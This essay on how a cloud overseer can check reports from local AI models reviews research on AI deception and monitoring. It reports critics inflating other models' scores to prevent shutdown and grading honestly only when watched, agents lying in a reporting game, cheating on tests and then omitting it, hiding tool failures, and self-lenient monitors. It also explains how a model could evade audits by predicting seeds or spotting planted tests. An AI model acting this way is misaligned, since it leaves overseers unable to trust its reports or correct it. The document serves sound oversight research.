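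Extra checking repaired most of the damage. In a linear team of programming agents, one faulty agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The score rose to 75.0 when every agent was told to challenge the others' work and an added inspector reviewed all messages. But that inspector could check the code for bugs. An inspector of the firm's reports would see only the reports, and a false statement that nothing happened would contain no similar error to find.

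The position of a faulty agent matters for language models, as it does in the tree models. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents in a star, with one at the hub and six around it, and made six of them faulty. On questions about safety, the agents' final accuracy was 94% when the honest agent was at the hub and 34% when a faulty one was. Zheng and colleagues conclude that groups of language models can tolerate far more faulty members than the classical limit of one third.

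That conclusion is doubtful. The experiments used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, and the "malicious" agents appear to have been weaker models that got such questions wrong. Unlike a compromised model, a weak model may accept a correction from a stronger one.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a defense that gives more weight to more confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses the confidence each agent reports. Seven agents answered 30 common-sense questions: four strong models, two weaker ones and one liar that always reported complete confidence. When all the agents could communicate with each other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% after they exchanged answers. One liar in seven is far below any classical limit, but it was enough here because the liar could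 raise its own weight by reporting high confidence.

In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards some of those it rates below its own. Accuracy then stayed at 69.5%. The firm's overseer should likewise ignore a local model's claims about its own reliability. Those agents could see the question and judge whether an answer made sense, but the overseer can't fully copy this defense because a false report about a payroll transfer can also make sense.

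A second source helps only if the overseer compares it with the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialized agents. None of the runs involved an attack, but in 90% of them the system had evidence that contradicted its mistake and did not use it.

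## Would a misaligned local model shade its reports?

A local model whose training penalized false alarms too heavily may describe doubtful events as slightly safer than they are, even if no attacker controls it. Economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser with slightly different aims. Experiments show that some language models slant their reports, although often not in the way this economic theory describes, and not always on purpose.

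### Why a biased reporter can only give rough grades

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

In the standard case, every event has a true severity between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The response that is best for the overseer equals the severity, and the one that is best for the local model is lower by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each model's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one that is best for it.

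Suppose *b* is 1/20, or 0.05. If the overseer believed exact numbers, the local model would do better by subtracting 0.05 from each. An overseer that understood this would add 0.05 back, the local model would then subtract 0.10, and so on. Exact numbers can't stay credible, but rough grades can. To understate an event, the local model would have to drop a whole grade, and the response might then be much lower than even the local model prefers. With this bias, the most informative grades are:

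| Grade | True severity | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| high | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

For an event of severity 0.60, the local model prefers a response of 0.55. Reporting "medium" leads to a response 0.15 above that, while reporting "low" leads to one 0.28 below it, so the model correctly reports "medium".

Lecture notes by Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derive how many grades are possible. At each boundary, the local model must be indifferent between the two neighboring grades, which makes each grade 4*b* wider than the one above it. Even if the narrowest grade has almost no width, the others need widths of at least 4*b*, 8*b* and so on. For *N* grades, these widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1:

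2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 1/20, three grades take up at least 0.6 of the scale and four would need 1.2, so at most three are possible. A bias of 1/10 allows only two. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out in *Noisy talk* that the messages contain no information when the bias is 1/4 or more.

The local model's downward bias makes its lowest grade cover the widest range. A report of "high" is quite precise because the local model has no incentive to exaggerate, but "low" covers more than half the scale. The formula gives only the maximum, and Dean notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them.

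### When silence counts as bad news

The theory changes if the overseer can verify whatever the local model sends. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from *verifiable disclosure*, in which the reporter can withhold information but can't lie. For example, a local model reporting on a payroll transfer might be able to attach or omit the original approval email, but not alter it.

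In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom argued that such a reporter will end up disclosing nearly everything. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains this "unraveling" argument for companies, and it also applies here. Suppose each email shows how suspicious the transfer is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the local model prefers the overseer's estimate to be low.

1. If the overseer treats a missing email as average, or 0.5, the local model attaches every email that shows less than 0.5.
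2. The missing emails now all lie between 0.5 and 1, so the overseer raises its estimate for them to 0.75.
3. The local model then does better to attach the emails between 0.5 and 0.75 as well, which raises the estimate for the rest to 0.875.

This continues until only the very worst emails are missing, and the overseer treats silence as the worst possible news.

The argument fails if the overseer doesn't know whether the email exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not harm their company's business. One explanation is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. In the firm, the finance director might approve some transfers by phone. Let *q* be the share of transfers that have an email, and *t* the level of suspicion above which the local model withholds it. At *t*,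 attaching the email and leaving it out must produce the same estimate, which gives

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

If a quarter of approvals are by phone, *t* is about 0.67. The local model then withholds the most suspicious third of the emails, and it has withheld an email for half of the transfers it reports without one. If only 1% of approvals are by phone, it withholds the most suspicious 9%. The firm could therefore learn more from the model's silence by requiring every approval to leave a record.

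### Where a trained model may behave differently

These results assume that the reporter knows its own aims, predicts how the overseer will interpret each report and chooses what to report accordingly, but a language model may do none of these things.

A trained model's weights stay fixed until the next update, so a model that habitually understates severity by 0.05 will probably keep doing so after the overseer starts adding 0.05 back. The firm could measure this error on events of known severity and correct for it, and the overseer might then learn more than the theory allows.

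Training can also produce strategic behavior without any planning by the model. If the firm rewards the local model according to how the overseer responds, training will favor whatever wording leads to the rewarded response. If the firm then adjusts the overseer and retrains the local model several times, the reports could become as vague as the theory predicts.

A model may be unable to describe its own tendencies accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. When the models answered direct questions about themselves, the correlation was only 0.04, and they understated their harmful behavior. Their predictions were somewhat better, and understated the harm much less, when the questions were about AI assistants in general. A model that predicts its own behavior this poorly could slant its reports without being able to tell the overseer.

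### Graders that were too kind

The local model judges another AI, the assistant on the same laptop. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, all eight models tested acted to protect another model, though nobody had told them to. The cases that matter for oversight by report are those in which a model graded the other too kindly.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a setup in which a "critic" model had to evaluate another model at a fictional company, and an accurate evaluation would have led to the other model's shutdown. The critic learned about its past dealings with the other model from documents it read during the task. Some critics raised the scores of poorly performing models enough to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

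Some critics pretended to grade accurately when they believed humans were monitoring them, and altered the scores when they believed nobody was. A local model that behaved this way would defeat a test with planted events if it could recognize the test. The study's highest rates, up to 99%, are for other behavior, such as disabling a shutdown mechanism, so they don't show how often critics inflated scores.

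The critics were large models that had information about what a bad grade would lead to. A firm could avoid telling its local models that their reports might get the assistant replaced, but the mail and files those models read could still reveal this.

### A game that rewarded false reports

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests false reporting more directly. Two agents controlled simulated drones exploring a grid, where each square was worth between −1 and 2 points. Agent 1 knew the value of every square, while Agent 2 knew only what Agent 1 reported. In each round, Agent 1 reported on four squares, Agent 2 chose one to visit, and Agent 1 then chose from the rest.

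Of 128 reports, 72 (56%) were false, and all eight runs included false reports. In the most common false reports, Agent 1 reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

An agent could gain by lying in this game. Both agents had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own score second. In the first round of one run, the best two squares were worth 2 and 1, so the team could earn 3 points whichever agent took which. Agent 2 chose first, so an honest report would probably have left Agent 1 with the 1. Agent 1 instead reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. Agent 2 then took the square worth 1, and Agent 1 took the square worth 2.

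The 56% therefore does not measure how often models lie without such an incentive. It may also overstate deliberate deception in this game, because Huang and colleagues counted every wrong value as misreporting. In the last round of the same run, Agent 1 also reported a square worth −1 as worth 1. This had no obvious benefit for Agent 1, since Agent 2 had a more attractive square to choose, so it may have been a mistake. Running the same game without the individual scores would show how many of the false reports depended on the incentive.

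Agent 2 didn't behave as the theory predicts either. Both agents wanted the better square, so a strategic receiver would have ignored Agent 1's reports about which square was better. Agent 2 took the square with the highest reported value in all four rounds of this run. An overseer that trusts its local models as readily could lose more to a biased reporter than the theory suggests.

### Leniency toward a model's own actions

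Models can also be biased when lying brings them no benefit. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate how risky or correct an action was. The same action appeared either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate it as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. In one test, models rated whether their own code was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when models rated the code in their next turn, and to 0.89 when they rated it in the same turn they wrote it. The ratings rose mainly for broken code, so raising the pass mark would not fully correct them.

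In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve unsafe code that hidden instructions had led the model to write. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Simply stating that the same model had produced the action did not cause the bias; the arrangement of the conversation mattered more. So if the firm's local model reads the assistant's actions in a log, it should be less affected than an assistant reviewing its own work, even if both are copies of the same model. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on prepared examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when judging its own actions.

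### Do models report their own misconduct?

An overseer could ask the assistant to report its own violations. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a way to report themselves to a monitor. A separate judge model identified misbehavior, such as using a leaked answer. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of these cases on average. When several monitors were available, most models tended to choose those that seemed least strict.

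The models also played down what they did report. Across all the tests, they gave a low severity rating to 474 of the 478 self-reported cases that the judge rated medium or high. An overseer would learn almost nothing from these ratings.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, because these models are good at using tools. But a model can use a reporting tool well and still not recognize that it has misbehaved, especially when the misbehavior is subtle, such as letting a user's age influence a recommendation. When they did report misbehavior, most of the models named its type fairly accurately, so they seem to have understood at least those cases.

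Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the misleading reports in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). Models wrote code for tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, and some cheated by passing the test while violating the specification. In 97% of 467 cheating episodes, the model's reasoning showed it had recognized the conflict. In about a third of the episodes, the model recognized the conflict but its report omitted it or gave a false impression.

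*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern across 44 model versions. The final reports mentioned the conflict in about 83% of episodes without cheating and about 51% of those with cheating. Silence was therefore nearly three times as common after cheating (49% compared with 17%). Silence is evidence of cheating, as Milgrom's argument suggests, but much weaker evidence than in the theory, because many models that hadn't cheated also failed to mention the conflict. Newer models were more open, at least when they hadn't cheated.

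### Are the experiments too contrived?

One objection is that researchers write scenarios that invite misbehavior. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. The scheming came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. It almost disappeared without that language, which businesses rarely use in their prompts.

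Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. This answers the specific criticism, but the scenario was still artificial, with a fictional company and documents that set up a relationship between the models. Song's team doesn't know why the models behaved this way, and the models may have been playing a role from their training data.

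Stronger evidence comes from ordinary malfunctions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that all 11 models tested sometimes hid failures caused by broken tools or missing files, though nothing in the instructions rewarded lying. These cases resemble the false claims of success that Advani studied, and a model could produce them without intending to deceive.

A second objection is that a model small enough for a laptop may be unable to deceive consistently. None of these experiments tests that directly, and the graders in the peer-preservation study were all far larger. A small model would probably struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning, or to tell a planted event from a real one.

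But a local model can mislead an overseer just by leaving one line out of a summary, and the overseer may never ask about it. Bias requires even less ability. All ten models that Khullar and colleagues studied, including smaller ones such as gpt-oss-20b, showed self-attribution bias in at least some tests. For the firm's laptops, unintended bias is therefore a more immediate concern than deliberate deception.

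### Why intent matters for the remedy

A model that is deliberately hiding something may send the same report as one that is just too lenient, but the two need different remedies.

The firm can usually reduce bias by changing how it uses the model. It can have the local model judge actions in a new conversation, have a different model judge them, or measure the typical error on known events and correct for it. These measures work because the model has no aim that would lead it to compensate for them.

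A model trying to hide something might respond to the same measures by understating events further, or by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test. The firm then needs evidence that the local model can't control. The firm should also avoid training the model on the checks used to detect lying, because the model could learn to pass them without becoming more honest.

Treating every distorted report as a lie is harmful too. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models used a verified record to decide whether a reporter was honest. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model identified every lying reporter, but it cleared honest reporters only 62% of the time in the simplest case, where the record agreed with the report. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model identified about 93% of liars and cleared 84% of honest reporters in the simplest cases. If the firm's overseer cleared honest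 reporters at the larger model's rate, it would wrongly distrust about 3,800 of 10,000 honest laptops.

### Training models to confess

Several groups have tried to train models to report their own misconduct. In work published in 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate report, called a *confession*, after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior.

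Separating the two rewards addresses the problem that Sobel and Crawford identified. If a confession lowered the reward for the task, the model would benefit from hiding its mistakes. With separate rewards, the bias in the confession should be close to zero, as long as the training rewards honesty accurately. A judge that accepted false confessions would reward those too. When a model confesses, it is also assessing something it has just done, and Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency in that situation.

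Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) applied a simpler method, *self-report fine-tuning*, to GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the model had to say truthfully whether the answer was correct.

They then gave the model a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to plan a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Before the training, the model never admitted to a hidden objective when questioned. Afterward, its answers almost perfectly distinguished runs with a hidden objective from runs without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's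 details, depending on the task.

After the training, the model carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before, so the method helps only if someone questions it and then acts on the answer. It made false admissions in at most 1% of runs without a hidden objective. But because harm is so rare at the firm, even that rate could produce far more false admissions than true ones if the overseer questioned the assistant about every event.

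A more basic limit is that the model could read its hidden objectives in its instructions, which it couldn't do with a learned bias. *Strangers to Themselves* gives some reason to doubt that even a completely honest model could report such a bias.

Two later projects vary the method. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the model normally behaves. Golchin and Wetter describe a 2026 experiment by Bruce Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek Korbak, who trained agents to call a reporting tool when they schemed. The training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

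Asking a model to confess seems to work much less well without any training. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 logs to the model gpt-5.6-sol. In each log, a database query had never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing results, then fill in a form with a section for anything unresolved.

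In the 100 cases with missing results, the form listed nothing as unresolved 70 times. It mentioned the missing results in the other 30, but the answer had already done so each time, so the form revealed nothing that the answer had hidden. When the query had returned its results, the form listed nothing as unresolved in all 100 cases. A form that lists nothing as unresolved should therefore raise the odds that a log is complete by a factor of only 1.4 (100/70).

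A plain request for honesty worked better. When Rocchia asked the question without the form and added "Be honest in your response," the number of answers that failed to mention the missing results fell from 73 to 9. Most of the answers that did mention them still used the old data and added a caveat. The firm could easily include the instruction in every request for a report, but an overseer would have to take the caveats seriously.

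The firm could train both the assistant and the local model to confess. But if the assistant's confession goes only into the log, the overseer will learn of it only if the local model passes it on. The assistant would need a separate channel to the overseer for its confession to serve as a check on the local model.

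## How can an overseer check what it was not shown?

A local model can report only the mistakes it detects, and it may not disclose all of those. The overseer can also check the model without its cooperation by auditing closed events at random, planting test events, requesting raw passages, working from reports that link each claim to its source, or consulting a record that the local model doesn't control.

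### Random audits of closed events

On a typical day, the firm's local models close 989,911 events, 10 of which are harmful. In a random audit, the overseer picks some of the closed events and reads the full log entry for each.

The overseer can't avoid this work by studying the 10,089 events it received. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for filters in general. Suppose every closed event is harmless on Monday and harmful on Tuesday, but the escalated events are identical on both days. Any estimate based only on the escalated events will be the same on both days, so it can't show whether the closed events were harmful.

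If *k* of *N* closed events are harmful and the overseer reads *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

With 1,000 audits, the chance is about 1%. To raise it to 95%, the overseer would have to read

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) = 989,911 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 256,000 events

That is more than a quarter of all the events the local models closed. Auditing that many would cost about $12,800 a day, at 1,000 tokens per event and $50 per million tokens, and would send a quarter of the staff's logged activity to the cloud. Spreading the audits out doesn't help much. At 1,000 audits a day, the overseer would need about 296 days to reach the same 95%, and by then the local models would have closed nearly 3,000 harmful events.

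A small audit can find no harmful events even when the local models have missed many. If the overseer reads 1,000 closed events and all are harmless, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the local models closed fewer than about 3,000 harmful events that day. They escalated 90 harmful events, so their recall could still be as low as 3%.

Small audits work much better for common errors:

| How common the error is | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
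|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 20 | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10 in 989,911 | about 256,000 |

If the local models left the sender's address out of one report in 20, the overseer would probably discover this by comparing 60 reports with their logs. It could make this comparison every day for a few dollars.

*Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) describes the same difficulty in chemistry, where a large model checks a smaller one that simulates the motion of atoms. A random audit of 1% of the atoms had about a 6% chance of including any part of one isolated failure.

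### Can a smarter audit do better?

An overseer could choose each audit in light of what it has already found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this doesn't help much if the audit has to work wherever the harmful events are. Suppose the firm wants an audit that wrongly passes a day with ten or more misses at most 5% of the time, and correctly passes a day with none at least 95% of the time. On a day with no misses, any such audit must read, on average, at least

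(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × 989,911 / 10 ≈ 89,000 closed events

An audit of fewer events could easily miss all ten harmful ones, and it would then proceed exactly as it does on a day with no harmful events.

The overseer can do much better if it knows where harm is likely. Suppose 200 of the day's closed events sent payroll or bank details outside the firm. The overseer could read all 200, and would then be certain to read the transfer with the forged approval if it was among them. Ordinary software should sort the events by which file went where, because a local model that misunderstood an event might also put it in the wrong category.

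Checking mainly the events that almost reached the escalation threshold is less reliable. In the web attack tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT often gave unfamiliar attacks very low scores, so many of the attacks it missed scored far below the threshold.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how hard it is to find rare violations, even with a targeted sample. The researchers wanted to estimate their automated scanners' recall, the share of violations the scanners caught. They expected a simple random sample to contain very few violations, so for each benchmark they aimed to have people review 25 transcripts the scanners had flagged and 25 they had not. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates had wide confidence intervals.

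All the calculations above also assume that the overseer recognizes harm perfectly. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, an audit of 256,000 events will produce about 256 false alarms and two or three real cases of harm, and someone has to investigate them all.

If the firm retrains its local models on the misses it found in an audit, it also needs a fresh sample to measure the improvement, because the models will probably do well on the events they were retrained on.

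### Who chooses the sample?

The overseer has to choose which events to audit. If a compromised local model chose them, it would leave out any event it was concealing. An uncompromised model might submit the events it was least certain about, and so leave out harmful events it had confidently classified as harmless. In either case, a clean audit would provide no evidence about the harmful events that were left out.

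It would be very hard to detect a biased choice from the choices alone. *Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts* (2026) calculates how many draws a general test needs to tell a biased selection from a random one. Suppose a laptop submits five of its 100 events each day. There are about 75 million possible sets of five. A laptop that always leaves out one particular event changes the probability of any outcome by at most ε = 0.05. The number of days needed to detect every bias of that size grows in proportion to

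√(number of possible sets) / ε² ≈ 8,700 / 0.0025 ≈ 3.5 million

The exact number depends on a constant, but no realistic value would make this practical. A test for one specific bias could be much faster, but the overseer would need to know which event to look for.

It is much easier for the overseer to draw the sample itself. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an auditing model reads transcripts that software draws without repeats. The software uses a fixed seed, a starting number that determines the sequence of draws, so that repeated audits examine the same transcripts in the same order. This makes the results easier to compare, but it would be dangerous at the firm because a local model that learned the seed could predict which events the overseer would read.

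The firm's overseer should therefore draw new random numbers each time, and only after the laptop has fixed its list of events. Software should then copy the chosen entries from the log, because a local model that described them would be writing another report. A compromised laptop might still alter an entry after learning that the overseer had chosen it, but signed logs can help prevent this.

### Planted test events

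The firm can measure recall with far fewer checks by planting harmful events itself. If it plants 100 and the local models escalate 90, their true recall on events of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. By comparison, 256,000 random audits might find only two or three misses.

However, the result applies only to the kinds of harm the firm planted. For example, a test with familiar attacks would not have shown how badly ModernBERT did on unfamiliar ones.

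The source of the test events can introduce another bias. The easiest way to make test events is to copy harmful events that the firm has already discovered. But if the firm discovered those events because the local models escalated them, they are the kind of event that the local models catch, so the models' recall will be higher on the copies than on harmful events in general.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also consider tests that use several versions of each event. Suppose the firm writes ten versions of every forged approval, with different wording and sender addresses. The local models might miss only 10% of all the versions but miss at least one version of half the forgeries. The second number matters more against an attacker who can keep trying until one version works. Neither number covers changes the firm didn't think to include.

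Planted events test the auditor as well as the local model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) studied AI auditors of code, scientific results and data. For data, the researchers injected the faults themselves, so they knew the right answers. The share of problems an auditor caught depended on which model read the material, how it read it, what it was instructed to look for, and how severe a problem had to be to count. A firm that reports a single recall figure should also report these settings.

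Realistic tests can be hard to run safely. If a planted approval is convincing enough, the assistant may send the real payroll file. The firm could use a fake file or a fake accountant, but each safeguard makes the test easier to recognize. A misaligned local model that recognized the tests could pass all of them.

### Reading on demand

An overseer can request the raw passages it considers important instead of accepting the local model's choice of evidence. Engineers who analyze video from cheap cameras had a similar problem, because a camera can't run a large model and sending all its video in high quality takes too much bandwidth.

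In many earlier systems, the camera chose what to send. Du, Pervaiz and colleagues (2020), in *Server-Driven Video Streaming for Deep Learning Inference*, let the server choose instead. Their system, DDS, works in two rounds:

1. The camera sends the whole video in low quality.
2. The server's model analyzes it and identifies regions where more detail might change the result.
3. The camera sends those regions again in high quality, and the server analyzes them.

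The server can tell from a blurry image that something might be there, though it often can't identify the object. On 49 videos, DDS matched or exceeded the accuracy of several other systems while using up to 59% less bandwidth. Vigil, one of those systems, had a small model on the camera choose the regions. It missed about 40% more objects than DDS and sent over 30% more data, even though its small model ran only three times as fast as the server's.

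The low-quality video matters because it covers the whole scene and comes from ordinary compression software, so no weak model decides which parts to leave out.

The firm could similarly have ordinary software on the laptop copy a few fixed fields from each logged event, such as the time, command, file name, recipient and sender's full address. At 50 tokens per event and $50 per million tokens, reading a million events a day would cost about $2,500 a day, compared with $50,000 for the full logs. The overseer could compare the address on the approval with the finance director's real one, notice the odd letter and ask for the whole message.

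If the decisive detail is in a field that the software doesn't copy, the short version of a text contains no trace of it, whereas a car in a blurry video is still visible. If the forged approval came from the finance director's real account, for example, the fixed fields would look normal. Even these fields reveal who wrote to whom and when, so the firm gives up some privacy for every event.

Reading on demand also takes longer. Du and colleagues found that over 90% of the objects DDS detected could be found in the first round, so most results didn't have to wait for the second. Still, *Learn to Compress (LtC)* (2023) points out that the delay grows with the number of rounds. It instead trains a small model to choose the regions on the camera, so that the camera sends the video only once. This model has the advantage of seeing the full-quality video, but the device is again choosing what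 the server receives. For the firm, an extra second matters little when the overseer reviews past events, but it can matter when the overseer has to approve an action before it happens. The overseer also can't get an answer from a laptop while it is switched off.

The aggregators in Wang and Mannby's simulation stopped making errors once they had the source. But they received it automatically, while the firm's overseer would have to decide to ask for it.

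### Reports that link to their sources

An overseer with the raw log can still miss the decisive entry among thousands of others. One solution is to organize the log without rewriting it, so that the overseer can trace every claim to the original text.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published a method for this in October 2026, together with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. The benchmark tests how well a monitor can review an AI agent's software work and find decisions that the user should check. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

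- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the documentation no longer mentions.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program's behavior that its existing tests don't detect. The monitor has to find where the code contradicts the documentation.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to that objection and has to identify the decision that caused it.

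Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, organizes an agent's log as follows:

1. A program splits the log into units of evidence. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit, and each command forms a unit together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, its position in the log and an identifier.
2. The program groups units into *behaviors*. Each behavior connects what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent said about it. The program relies on explicit links, such as an identifier that connects a reply to a message.
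3. It groups the behaviors by task and links tasks that refer to each other.
4. A monitor model reads the result and cites the identifiers of the units that support its findings.

The program follows fixed rules in the first three steps and never calls a language model, so the same log always produces the same graph and no weak model can reword the evidence. A cheap laptop could probably run it. In the payroll case, if the log links the request, the approval message and the command that sent the file, the program could place them next to each other.

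Sun and colleagues compared the graph with direct access to the original material for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor had to do | Original material | Behavior graph |
|---|---|---|
| Find requirements missing from the documentation | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Locate the code that had changed | 0.41 | 0.56 |
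| Explain how the program's behavior had changed | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Identify the decision that the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Cite at least one correct unit of evidence for that decision | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. Scores rose by 0.15 for locating changed code but by only 0.03 for explaining the changes. Explanations were scored strictly, with no credit unless the monitor explained at least four of the five changes correctly.

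Scores remained low even with the graph. In FeedbackTrace, the best models cited none of the correct evidence in 39% of sessions. These results may understate what current models can do, because all eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low.

The graph also helped with long sessions. Without it, the share of FeedbackTrace sessions in which three of the models cited correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest. In the longest third, the graph raised that share by about 11 percentage points.

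False alarms are a bigger problem for the firm. In the main test, every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth reporting, and the monitors' instructions said so. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which only half the cases needed a report. On FeedbackTrace sessions, the graph raised GLM-5.3's recall from 46% to 54% and lowered its false positive rate from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall was 94%, but its false positive rate was 84%. Even a 16% rate would be far too high for screening a million events, though it might be acceptable for a closer look at a few hundred high-risk transfers.

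Sun and colleagues also added the graph to OpenAI's Codex, in a system that prompts the agent to review its own work. In one of five cases, Codex's checks of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored response. Codex didn't tell the user about this without the review system, but with it reported that nobody had tested the live connection. With the system, Codex also disclosed the main problem in the other four cases. However, Sun and colleagues ran each comparison only once, and the review instructions may have contributed as much as the graph.

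### A second channel

Linking a report to its source doesn't help if the source is wrong. The overseer then needs evidence that reaches it by another route.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why such a check belongs at the ends of a system. Its example is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The network might damage the file, but so might either disk, the memory or a software bug. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers.

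"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" recommends an *end-to-end check* for sending a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its disk, calculates the checksum again and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, the program starts over. This detects damage at any step, including steps nobody thought to protect.

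"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT, where a network used a checksum to protect each packet as it traveled from one gateway computer to the next. The checksum did not protect data inside a gateway, but programmers assumed that the network was reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

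The firm could make the same mistake by checking only that reports arrive intact and in the right format. These checks protect a report on its way to the overseer, but the local model may have made an error when it wrote the report.

Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about delivery confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but these confirmations were of little use because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the program that did the work could confirm that. Likewise, an assistant's record that it called a refund tool doesn't show that the customer received any money, so the overseer should look for the refund in the payment database. Such checks may also discourage false claims. In Advani's telecom conversations, where the customer could check the system independently, only 3% of failures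 were false successes.

The overseer could check the payroll transfer through several second channels. The firm's mail server has the sender's real address, and an approvals database would show that the director never approved the transfer. The overseer could also send the director a question through an established contact, which would work even if the attacker had taken over the director's email account.

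Better local models are still useful when there are end-to-end checks. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network that loses one message in 100. A file split into 500 messages would arrive complete less than 1% of the time, so the program would spend nearly all its time starting over. A more reliable network would avoid many of those retries, although the final check would still be necessary. Similarly, a better local model would leave fewer errors for the firm's other checks to find.

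The main drawback is that each kind of action needs its own check. A payment leaves a record at the bank and an email leaves one on the mail server, but an assistant that reads a confidential file on the laptop's disk may leave no record outside the laptop.

### Is another model a second channel?

The firm could also have a model from a different family read each log. Both models would still rely on the same log, so if someone has altered it, both will read the altered version.

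Two models also tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful events. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same event only 1% of the time. With an error correlation *c*, the share that both miss is

0.1² + c × 0.1 × 0.9

If the correlations were the same as on forecasting questions (0.40 between families and 0.68 between copies of one model), two models from different families would both miss 4.6% of harmful events, and two copies of one model would both miss 7.1%. Adding a second model from a different family could therefore cut missed events by about half. It would also add false alarms, and the laptop would need enough memory to run it.

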